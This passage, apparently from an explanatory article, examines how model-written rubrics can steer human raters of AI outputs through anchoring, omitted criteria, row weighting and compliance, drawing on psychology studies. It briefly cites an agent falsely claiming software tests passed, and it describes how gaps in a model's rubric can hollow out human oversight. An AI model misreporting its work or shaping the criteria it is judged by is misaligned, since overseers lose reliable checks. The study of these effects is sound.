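# Anchoring of human raters by model-written rubrics and suggested criteria

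## What are model-written rubrics, and where do human raters meet them?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "states the correct dose", that people use to judge a piece of work, often with points or yes/no checks. Teachers grade essays with rubrics, and AI developers now grade the output of language models with them. Increasingly, a language model also writes the rubric. Raters, the people who score, compare or label outputs, then work from the model's list, which may change their conclusions. Steering means any change, for better or worse, that model-written material makes in a human judgment.

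### Why developers collect human ratings

Much of the demand for ratings comes from training. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a new answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *RubricHub* (2026) traces early methods of aligning language models to comparisons of this kind. Developers also use ratings to test a system, for example by having people score a sample of a chatbot's answers before release.

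Human raters are also used to check LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs in place of a person. An LLM judge is cheap and fast, but its scores mean little until they have been compared with human ones. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI, six raters each labeled 30 model responses for whether they showed a particular violation. The raters matched the LLM judge in 86.7% of comparisons and each other in 88.9%, so the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

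In all these jobs the rating has value because it comes from outside the system under test.

### Why rubrics have spread

When a task has a checkable result, such as a math problem or a program with tests, developers can reward correct results directly, without a rater. Medical advice and travel plans have no answer key, and a rater's preference between two answers doesn't include the reasons for it. A rubric helps by splitting "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that a judge can settle one at a time.

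Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, date the large-scale use of rubrics as training rewards to 2025 and 2026. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) states, "Rubrics are quietly becoming reward functions." Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point to rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but note that developers often document the practice only partially. Testing has also shifted toward rubrics. For most evaluations, Google Cloud's *evaluation overview* recommends "adaptive rubrics", which are a new set of pass/fail tests for each prompt.

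A rubric for one particular prompt or task is a per-item rubric. Its appeal is precision: "is the answer complete?" fits every medical question loosely and none of them well. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested several LLM judges on health questions and found that they picked good answers over bad ones more accurately with per-item rubrics than with general ones or none. (The bad answers came from a model that had instructions to follow rubrics for unrelated questions, so the contrast was a crude one.)

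Writing rubrics by hand takes a lot of labor. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, or nearly ten per dialogue. Few teams can pay for that much expert work, but a model can draft a list of criteria for any prompt on request.

### From a prompt to a rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a "walking tour for the elderly". A good answer needs rest breaks and accessible routes, though the request mentions neither. The paper calls these implicit requirements, as opposed to the explicit ones a user states. The example comes from guidelines for human rubric writers, but a model that writes rubrics also has to include implicit requirements.

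Suppose the full prompt is "Plan a two-hour walking tour of Lisbon for the elderly." The developer first wraps it in an instruction. The template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) directs the model to break the prompt into criteria that a judge can mark yes, part or no, rather than answer it. The model then picks out the explicit requirements (a route on foot, in Lisbon, lasting two hours) and infers the implicit ones. Rest breaks and step-free streets are easy to think of. Shade, toilets and a way to leave early are also reasonable, and nothing in the prompt settles where to stop, so the model has to decide what matters.

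It then rewrites each requirement as a single check and ranks the checks. One template that Zhang and colleagues reproduce sorts them into hard constraints, core task, optional style points and pitfalls, and describes the result as a checklist for "a human or an AI evaluator". Dhole's template asks for whole-number points instead, with negative points for failures. An invented rubric for the Lisbon prompt might look like this, with the verdicts on one draft plan in the last column:

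| Criterion | Type | Points | Holds for the draft plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route takes about two hours | Explicit | 3 | Yes |
| The plan includes regular rest breaks | Implicit | 3 | No |
| The route avoids stairs and steep hills | Implicit | 3 | Yes |
| The plan lists the stops in order | Style | 1 | Yes |
| The plan includes a landmark that does not exist | Pitfall | −2 | No |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the verdicts into a training reward by adding up the points for each wanted criterion the answer meets and each pitfall it avoids, then dividing by the total possible points, ignoring minus signs. The draft plan earns 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 9 out of 12, or 0.75. If the row on rest breaks were deleted, the same plan would earn a perfect 9 out of 9, and every remaining verdict would still be correct.

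Developers also differ on whether the rubric writer should see the answers. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes candidate responses along with the task, so the model can write criteria that address real differences between them. Zhang and colleagues hid the responses from their human rubric writers so that no one could tailor the criteria to a favorite.

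### Where people come in

People meet model-written criteria at several points, and the division of labor differs at each.

| Point of contact | What the model decides | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with a model's rubric | The criteria, their wording and usually their weights | Whether the answer meets each one |
| Editing a model's draft | The starting list and its structure | What to keep, change, delete or add |
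| Starting from a suggested attribute list | Which qualities come up first | Which of them matter, and the overall verdict |
| Checking a model's verdicts | A provisional answer on each criterion, and sometimes the criteria too | Whether to accept or correct that answer |

In *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people score AI responses with model-written rubrics. The system builds tests of AI agents from records of real use. For each unwanted behavior, such as claiming that software tests passed without running them, a language model drafts a rubric with levels from 0 to 5. The developers reviewed the rubrics in their standard catalog by hand. To check the system, two raters independently read each of 100 cases and scored a model's response by the rubric's level definitions. They couldn't see the LLM judges' scores or the name of the model that wrote the response, so the judges'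 scores couldn't sway them, but they still relied on the rubric to define a good response.

The raters could also grade the rubric itself and tag its defects. They most often complained about unclear boundaries between neighboring scores (21 mentions). Other tags covered ambiguous wording, unreachable levels and a mismatch with the behavior's definition. No tag was specifically for considerations the rubric had left out, though raters could have used the mismatch tag for some of them.

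Editing a model's draft gives people more control over the rubric, at least in principle. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in PowerPoint, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics, including the code that scores each item. Six experts spent about 150 hours in total on two rounds, one to revise the drafts and one to review each other's. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts also built on model drafts, set the weights themselves, and passed each rubric to at least one more expert in the field. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for improving automatic rubrics but still recommends that experts always review the results, because they are "far from perfect". It adds that reviewing takes much less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

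In commercial tools, reviewing the rubrics can be optional, so a developer in a hurry may never read them. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* shows developers how to generate rubrics separately to review before using them, and a Google Cloud blog post says users can customize the tests "if needed".

Experts can also write the criteria before a model reviews them. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts decided what mattered and wrote the criteria, and then a model flagged the ones that looked compound or ambiguous. An expert chose whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged item.

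A suggested attribute list is looser than a rubric. The rater might see "accuracy, tone, completeness, safety" and then give an overall opinion, with no score for each item. The rater is free to ignore the list, but reading it may still affect their opinion. Such a list can even come before comparative judgment, in which the rater chooses the better of two pieces of work as wholes.

A suggested label, or pre-annotation, is a model's answer that a rater sees and then accepts or corrects. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. A product team chooses or writes the criteria, and a language model rewrites custom ones into a more structured form for the LLM judges. Reviewers then see a first-pass judge's labels with the relevant claims highlighted, and must pick their own label instead of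 clicking "approve". Their labels, chosen with that judge's answer in view, help determine which judges count toward the automated score.

### Names for what can go wrong, and for how to measure it

Anchoring occurs when a person's judgment shifts toward a value or answer they saw beforehand. A rater who has just read "4 out of 5" tends to score closer to 4 than one who has not. A list of criteria contains no number like this, so it is an open question how far findings about numeric anchors apply to it.

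Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what the machine did not flag, without adequate checking. The tendency to miss things matters most for rubrics, where the danger is often a missing criterion. Over-reliance is narrower and means doing worse with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer. Raw percentages can overstate it, because two raters who nearly always answer "fail" will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore correct for chance, using Cohen's kappa for two raters and Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for more. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses both kappas for this reason.

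Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters in the study by Min and colleagues agreed on pass or fail in 81% of 84 cases. They passed only 16.7% of responses, and two people passing responses at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.31 with unrounded figures.

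Researchers can use blind ratings and planted errors to check whether a rater is still judging independently. A blind rating is made before, or without, seeing the model's criteria, labels or scores. The graders for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) wrote their own rubrics and scores before looking at the automatic ones. They called the automatic rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable every time, yet their own scores correlated only moderately with the automatic scores (0.54). Approval after the fact is evidently easy to get, and the blind scores are more informative. A planted error is a wrong suggestion or criterion that researchers insert to test whether raters notice it.

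Criteria drift, the change in a person's criteria as they see more of the outputs they are judging, makes all of this harder. Someone who has read ten tours of Lisbon may start to care about shade, which nobody listed at the start and which can't be added to a fixed rubric.

### The worry and the hope

The main concern is that a human check adds little if the system being checked also supplied the criteria. If the Lisbon rubric lacked its row on rest breaks, a careful rater could mark every item correctly, agree perfectly with a colleague and with the LLM judge, and still approve a plan that gives an 80-year-old nowhere to sit for two hours.

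But people also overlook things. A healthy 25-year-old rater may never think of rest breaks, and a list that includes them can lead the rater to correctly reject a response they would have carelessly approved. On this view, the model's list works like any good checklist, and a rater who refuses to look at it gives up useful help.

Chen and colleagues cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which models drafted rubrics, experts refined them, and people who shared the rubrics then agreed more with one another. Higher agreement alone doesn't show that a rubric helped, because raters agree more whether it reminds them of a real requirement or causes them all to overlook the same gap.

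## How could a list of criteria change what a rater decides?

A rubric can influence a rater in ways other than including or omitting a row on rest breaks. It may come with a score that pulls the rater's own score toward it. It may give a minor matter extra weight by spreading it over many rows, or require raters to explain a judgment they would have made better without explaining it. Raters may also follow a rubric while privately disagreeing with it.

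Distinguishing these routes is useful because fixing one can leave the others in place. TraceDance hid the LLM judges' scores from raters, for example, but hiding scores can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

Psychologists and decision analysts studied most of the ways a list could change a rater's decision decades before language models wrote rubrics. Participants in their experiments estimated river lengths, worked out why cars wouldn't start and chose business schools. The results show how a list can influence people's judgments, but not how strongly a model's rubric does.

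### Anchoring on a number

Tversky and Kahneman describe the classic anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. A 55-point gap between the arbitrary numbers produced a 20-point gap between the median estimates, a ratio of 0.36 (known as the anchoring index). Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

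People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so larger first numbers led to larger estimates. A rater who works down a rubric also forms a partial result after the first few rows, so the order of the rows could matter too. This is only an analogy, since grading a travel plan is very different from doing five seconds of arithmetic.

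The basic effect has held up well. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared high anchors with low ones. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. But the effects varied widely, and about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

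Some of those differences matter for rubrics. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was present but people didn't have to consider it, when it measured something different from what they were judging, and when they knew it was random. It was also weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate, contrary to the early result with the wheel. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a blog post last updated in 2021, accepts that a person who has just read that the world's most expensive car costs $5 million may well guess a higher price for a BMW, but rejects the more controversial claim that numbers unrelated to the question have this effect.

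An LLM judge's "4 out of 5" is a strong anchor because it rates the same response the rater is judging, usually on the same scale, and the rater has to consider it. The "3 points" printed next to a criterion such as "the plan includes rest breaks" measures the criterion's importance rather than the response's quality, so it should have little effect on whether the rater decides the criterion is met. If raters set the points themselves, though, a suggested 3 is an anchor for the number they have to choose.

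### Why would a first number matter at all?

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon, typically at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks a river might be 2,000 to 3,000 miles long will stop near 3,000 when adjusting down from a high anchor and near 2,000 when adjusting up from a low one.

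Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) proposed a rival account called selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people imagine that it is about that long and look for facts that fit, such as its course down most of the country. If the number is 200 miles, they may think only of the stretch through Louisiana. When they then estimate the length, those facts come to mind most easily.

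Insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility have different implications for a list of criteria without scores. Insufficient adjustment needs a starting value, which such a list doesn't provide. Selective accessibility seems to need only a question, so if this account were right, the wording of a criterion could anchor a rater without any number. For example, if a rubric includes the question "Does the plan avoid stairs?", a rater might test the idea that it does, notice the flat stretches and remember them when judging the plan as a whole.

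Strack and Mussweiler supported their account with three experiments. In the first, 32 students judged whether a landmark, such as the Brandenburg Gate, was larger or smaller than a given number of meters, and then estimated its size. When both questions were about the same dimension, such as height, the high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart. When one question was about height and the other about width, the gap shrank to 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing the dimension shouldn't have mattered.

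In the second experiment, which also had 32 students, participants compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C, and then estimated the temperature either there or in Hawaii. They also answered a similar pair of questions about the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. Across both topics, the higher anchor raised estimates for the object participants had compared with it and lowered estimates for the very different one. Seeing a high score for one response might likewise make a second, very different response look worse, although eight people per group is weak evidence.

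In the third experiment, 67 students answered on a computer that timed them. Plausible anchors made the comparison slower and the later estimate faster, as one would expect if people had already gathered relevant facts. Absurd anchors also moved estimates, for example when the question was whether the river Elbe, which is 1,165 km long, is longer or shorter than 45,000 km.

Later research has not supported either explanation well. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) repeated a test from a later study in the same line of work, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*. Four experiments failed to reproduce the result, and a fifth, using a different method, also found no sign of selective accessibility.

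Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, then tested the older explanation. If people need time to move away from an anchor, those in a hurry should stay closer to it. Four preregistered studies with 898 people found no such effect. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that were half or double the true value. The high hints produced estimates about 1,570 km longer than the low ones, even though the rivers were equally long on average. A time limit cut the median response time from 266 to 124 seconds without making the anchoring significantly stronger. (The hurried group barely reported more time pressure than the others, so this particular study was a weaker test than the design suggests.)

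Röseler and colleagues consider selective accessibility falsified and would discard the current version of insufficient adjustment, though they still think some adjustment model is the most promising explanation. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, a conference paper, argues for keeping both. Psychologists can predict fairly well that a relevant number will shift an estimate toward it, but they can't explain why. The idea that a criterion without a number anchors people in the same way rests on selective accessibility, which failed to replicate, so it needs evidence of its own.

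### The missing branch

A bare list can affect people through what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), using a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

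People who saw the full tree put about 8 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under starting system, ignition and vandalism combined. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. The missing causes still existed, so this group should have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put 14 there. Only about 6 of the 39 cases went under that heading, and people spread the rest over the causes they could see.

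Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate for the last branch still rose by only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree but didn't fully make up for the omissions.

Many rubrics have an item like the fault tree's last branch, such as a row for overall quality or a box for comments. The fault tree results suggest that raters will underuse this item, even if a developer is counting on it to cover anything the model left out.

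The comparison is uncertain because Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to recall causes from memory, whereas a rater has the response on the screen, and something in the text may bring a missing criterion to mind. A plan that sends elderly people up a long staircase could remind a rater of steep streets even if no criterion mentions them. But many faults are things a response leaves out. A plan without rest breaks may contain nothing to remind the rater of them, and in such cases the fault tree seems a fair comparison.

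Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure what each branch covers, and so assign a missing cause to a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust the tree and assume that anything left out is rare (credibility). To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could come up with.

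If availability explains why raters overlook a missing criterion, any source that names the criterion could remind them. If the cause is ambiguity, clearer definitions would help. Credibility is the more worrying explanation for model-written lists, because these tend to look neat and thorough, and raters might take that as a sign that nothing is missing.

### The criteria people forget on their own

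The fault tree is a reason not to show people a list, but raters without a list also miss things, often ones they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important personal choice. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, checked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The remaining checked objectives were ones they had recognized only after seeing them on the list.

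| Choice | Participants | Relevant objectives checked | Matched to their own list | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, already chosen | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, already chosen | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, still to be chosen | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The extra time made no visible difference for the internship group, who had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

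The forgotten objectives were also important to the students. In the second study, students ranked their top ten objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% put one they had missed at the top. In the internship study, students rated importance from 1 to 9. The objectives they had missed but later recognized averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had written unaided.

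Bond and colleagues found something similar at Seagate, a disk drive maker that was building a software company. One of them interviewed 12 executives about the new company's objectives, prompted them by category, and let them revise their lists afterward. The average executive had named 36% of the 39 specific objectives on the combined list. The executives then agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because an executive in a meeting may agree to an objective that they would not have checked in private.

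But the list may have given people new objectives instead of helping them recognize their own. Bond and colleagues considered whether students checked extra items to look thorough. They thought this unlikely, because the answers were anonymous and the students later rated the added objectives as important. The internship ratings also included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it averaged only 2.9. The students were selective with the master lists too, and left roughly half of the items unchecked.

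This evidence doesn't quite settle whether the students recognized what they already valued or were persuaded by the list. They rated each item's importance only after reading the list, so a persuasive item might have led them to check it and rate it highly on the spot. We would need to know what the students valued beforehand, and their own lists are a poor record of that if people forget half of what they value. The same difficulty arises when a rater accepts a model's criterion, because the rater would say "I should have thought of that" in either case.

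Still, the studies are a good argument for giving people lists, as Bond and colleagues themselves argue, though they concede that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. To make the list for their first study, they brainstormed, talked to former students, and later added objectives that participants had written in. At Seagate they combined 12 people's views. They attribute much of the value of such lists to combining many people's ideas. A rubric from a single model may be just as long without drawing on several people's views, in which case its gaps could be the same for every rater who uses it.

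Other kinds of help may work better than a list of finished criteria. A follow-up paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), compared several ways of getting people to list more objectives. Giving people category names increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality, and so did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Giving them sample objectives helped less. The warning directly addresses the problem seen with the fault tree, where people failed to notice that items were missing.

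### More rows, more weight

Even when a list of criteria leaves nothing out, how it divides the subject into items affects the result. Suppose a rubric has four format checks, one accuracy check and one safety check. Response X passes all four format checks but is inaccurate and unsafe. Response Y is accurate and safe but passes only one format check. If every item counts equally, X scores four and Y scores three.

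If each criterion is worth one point, X scores 4/6 and Y scores 3/6, so X wins. But a rater might think accuracy and safety together deserve 70% of the weight, which leaves 30% for the four format checks, or 7.5% each. With those weights, X scores 0.30 and Y scores 0.70 + 0.075 = 0.775, so Y wins.

| Scoring | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Six items, equal points | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy and safety get 70% of the weight | 0.30 | 0.775 |
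| Format merged into one item, three items with equal points | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The last row of the table keeps equal points but merges the four format checks into one item, with partial credit for the share of checks that a response passes. With only that change, Y wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about format, accuracy or either response.

More generally, if accuracy and safety together have weight *w*, X scores 1 − *w* and Y scores *w* + (1 − *w*)/4. Y wins when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If all six items get equal points, accuracy and safety have only 33% of the weight, so X wins. A model that writes four format checks because format is easy to check therefore determines the result, probably without any instructions on how much format should matter.

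A developer can remove this arithmetic effect by letting raters choose the weights, but splitting a criterion also affects the weights they choose. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people assign weights to attributes arranged in trees with different amounts of detail. People gave the same part of a tree more total weight when it was divided into more specific attributes. A person who gives "format" 30% as one item will tend to give more than 30% in total to headings, length, bullet points and tone.

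Fischhoff and colleagues had found a similar effect with their car fault tree. People judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. If that holds for rubrics, splitting a criterion in two matters more than describing it at length.

One explanation is that people start by giving every criterion equal weight and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005) described a bias of this kind in probability judgments, where people's estimates lean toward an even split across whatever categories they are shown. This resembles insufficient adjustment from an anchor, except that the anchor depends on the number of criteria and isn't written on the page.

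The harm from this bias depends on how close the responses are in quality. Suppose that splitting raises the weight a rater gives format from 30% to 45%. X then scores 0.45 and Y about 0.66, so Y still wins, but by less than half the original margin. The rater would have to give format more than 57% of the weight for X to score higher. If the responses were closer in quality, a much smaller increase could reverse the ranking.

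### Judging by reasons

Scoring with a rubric also changes the task. A rater who could have said "this one is better" must now consider one aspect after another. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found that this can make judgments worse.

In their first study, students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who only tasted the jams before rating them.

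The second study, on choosing college courses, is closer to the situation of a rater with a rubric. Some students analyzed the reasons for their preferences, as in the jam study, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who had done neither.

Wilson and Schooler thought that the two exercises did harm in different ways. When people look for reasons, they find the ones that are easy to put into words, which aren't necessarily the ones that made them like the jam. They then judge by the reasons they found. Evaluating many attributes made the courses seem more alike, because every course has some good and some bad points. Ratings made with a long rubric might bunch together in the same way.

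This may not fully apply to raters using rubrics. It is odd to call students wrong about which jam they like because experts disagree. The students in the reasons groups also had to find their own reasons, whereas a rubric provides them, and good criteria might keep raters from relying on poor ones.

The type of judgment also matters. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating uncertain quantities. This suggests that a rubric is more likely to hurt judgments of humor or charm than judgments of whether a dose is correct. Much of what developers ask raters to judge, such as whether an explanation is helpful, falls in between.

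### Following a rubric without believing it

A rater may know that response Y is better and still give X the higher score because the rater was told to apply the six-item rubric with equal points for each item. This is compliance rather than a cognitive bias, since the rater's job is to follow the scoring rules. The rater hasn't forgotten safety or come to care more about format.

Compliance still changes the data. A developer who treats the score as evidence that people prefer X is wrong about people's preferences, even if the raters' judgment was sound. Omissions from the list cause the same problem. A rater may notice that the walking tour has no rest breaks but award full marks because no criterion covers them.

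A rater who thinks of rest breaks but follows the rubric anyway looks the same from the outside as one who never thought of them. A reminder would help the rater who forgot, but the one who complied needs somewhere to record the objection. Asking "Which response do you think is better?" after the rubric score would reveal that disagreement. It would do much less for a rater whose own opinion had shifted.

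Compliance can be desirable too. A hospital that gives every nurse the same checklist wants them to apply it consistently, without reconsidering whether each item belongs there. The same is true of rating criteria that people have chosen with care. Compliance becomes a problem when a model has chosen the criteria and the developer still describes the scores as an independent human check.

### What has to be on the screen?

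The routes depend on different features of what the rater sees.

| Route | What sets it off | Does a bare list of criteria do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a value | A score or verdict on the thing the rater is judging | No, on present evidence |
| Omission | A list that people treat as complete | Yes |
| Weighting | Several rows for one concern | Yes |
| Reason-giving | Having to judge or explain each aspect separately | Only if raters work through it item by item |
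| Compliance | An instruction to apply the criteria | No, but it needs no score either |

A verdict such as "fail" only partly fits the first row. A rater can't adjust it by degrees, so the experiments with rivers and percentages are a loose guide to its effect. Separate research covers automation bias toward such verdicts.

A suggested attribute list with no scores and no duty to use it can still influence a rater through omission and weighting. A rater who confirms an LLM judge's verdicts on a model-written rubric may be subject to all five routes. An experiment that only compares that rater with one who works without a rubric or verdicts can't show which routes changed the score.

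## How can steering be told apart from real help?

When a rubric changes a rater's verdict, the new verdict may be better or worse than the one the rater would have given alone. To tell which, developers need to know the right verdict, but the signs they usually look at don't show whether a verdict is right. Both good advice and blind copying can make raters who share a model's list agree more with one another, feel more confident and match the model more often.

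### Agreement without accuracy

A shared suggestion can make raters agree more often without making them more accurate. Suppose two raters answer yes or no at random, so they agree 50% of the time. Then both see the same random suggestion, and each independently copies it with probability 0.6 and guesses otherwise. Both copy it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and then they always agree. In the other 64%, at least one is guessing, so they agree half the time, which adds 32%. Agreement rises to 68%, while each rater's accuracy stays at 50%.

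Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem, because Cohen's kappa also rises, from 0 to 0.36. The raters also match the suggestion 80% of the time, up from 50%. In a group of five such raters, unanimous answers would rise from 6% of cases to 33%. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar rise among five real annotators, from 8% to 38%, when a model had already filled in the labels. Real annotators don't answer at random, but the rise alone can't show that their labels improved.

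Language models can agree on wrong answers too. For *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark built from Nepali discussions of migration, three models had to choose a persona for each comment. They agreed with one another but scored only 0.47 to 0.49 against human reference labels, where 1 is a perfect score. When they could abstain, they scored 0.67 to 0.75. They had been assigning personas to comments where people saw none, a mistake that was visible only by comparison with the human labels.

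Human labels can help tell steering apart from real help only if people make them independently. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) found in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* that when people corrected a grammar program's output instead of labeling from scratch, their labels were worse and the program looked more accurate than it was.

People's confidence is no better a guide to whether they were steered or helped. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting one on others. Average reported confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who received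 more wrong answers from it weren't noticeably less confident.

### How strong is the pull?

The anchoring index, which works out at 0.36 for the wheel of fortune experiment, comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 students first estimated 15 uncertain quantities, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers became the low and high anchors. Another 103 students judged whether each quantity was above or below an anchor and then estimated it. The index is:

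anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Suppose two groups of raters rate the same response, but one group sees an LLM judge's score of 80 and the other sees a score of 40. If their median ratings are 70 and 54, the index is (70 − 54)/(80 − 40) = 0.4.

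With a third group that sees no score, researchers can measure how far each score moves raters. If that group's median is 60, the high score moved raters (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5 of the way toward it, and the low score moved them (54 − 60)/(40 − 60) = 0.3 of the way. The third group has to consist of real raters. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* used the officially reported disease rate instead of such a group, so its index mixes the effect of the anchor with people's ignorance of the rate.

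A high anchoring index isn't necessarily bad. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of 0.49. *Fooling with facts* (2019) found 0.61, but its anchors were useful hints, usually about the past size of the quantity being estimated, so people who moved toward them were using evidence.

Weight of advice is a similar measure for one person, who gives a rating, sees some advice and then may revise the rating:

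weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A rater who starts at 50, sees a suggested score of 80 and ends at 62 has moved 12 of the 30 points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. If two independent estimates are equally good, it is sensible to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually take too little advice by that standard, so a weight of 0.4 is no evidence of blind copying.

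Different behavior can also produce the same average. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it the rest of the time. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colors with a machine's help, and averaging was the most common strategy.

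The formula can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the first rating (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026). A rater who starts at 50, sees 52 and ends at 55 has a weight of 2.5. Some researchers drop such values, which removed about 13% of the observations in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*.

A more basic problem with using weight of advice for rubrics is that it requires advice in the form of a number, which a bare list of criteria doesn't provide, and an initial rating, which raters don't make if they use the rubric from the start.

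### Was the advice right?

With yes-or-no answers, researchers often report the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed with the AI changed their answer to match it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that this measure can't show whether people were right to switch. Two other measures separate the cases by who was right at the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both, and in plain words the formulas are:

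relative AI reliance = switches to a right answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose two raters each disagree with a model in 30 cases, and the model is right in 20 of them.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model is right (20 cases) | 15 | 11 |
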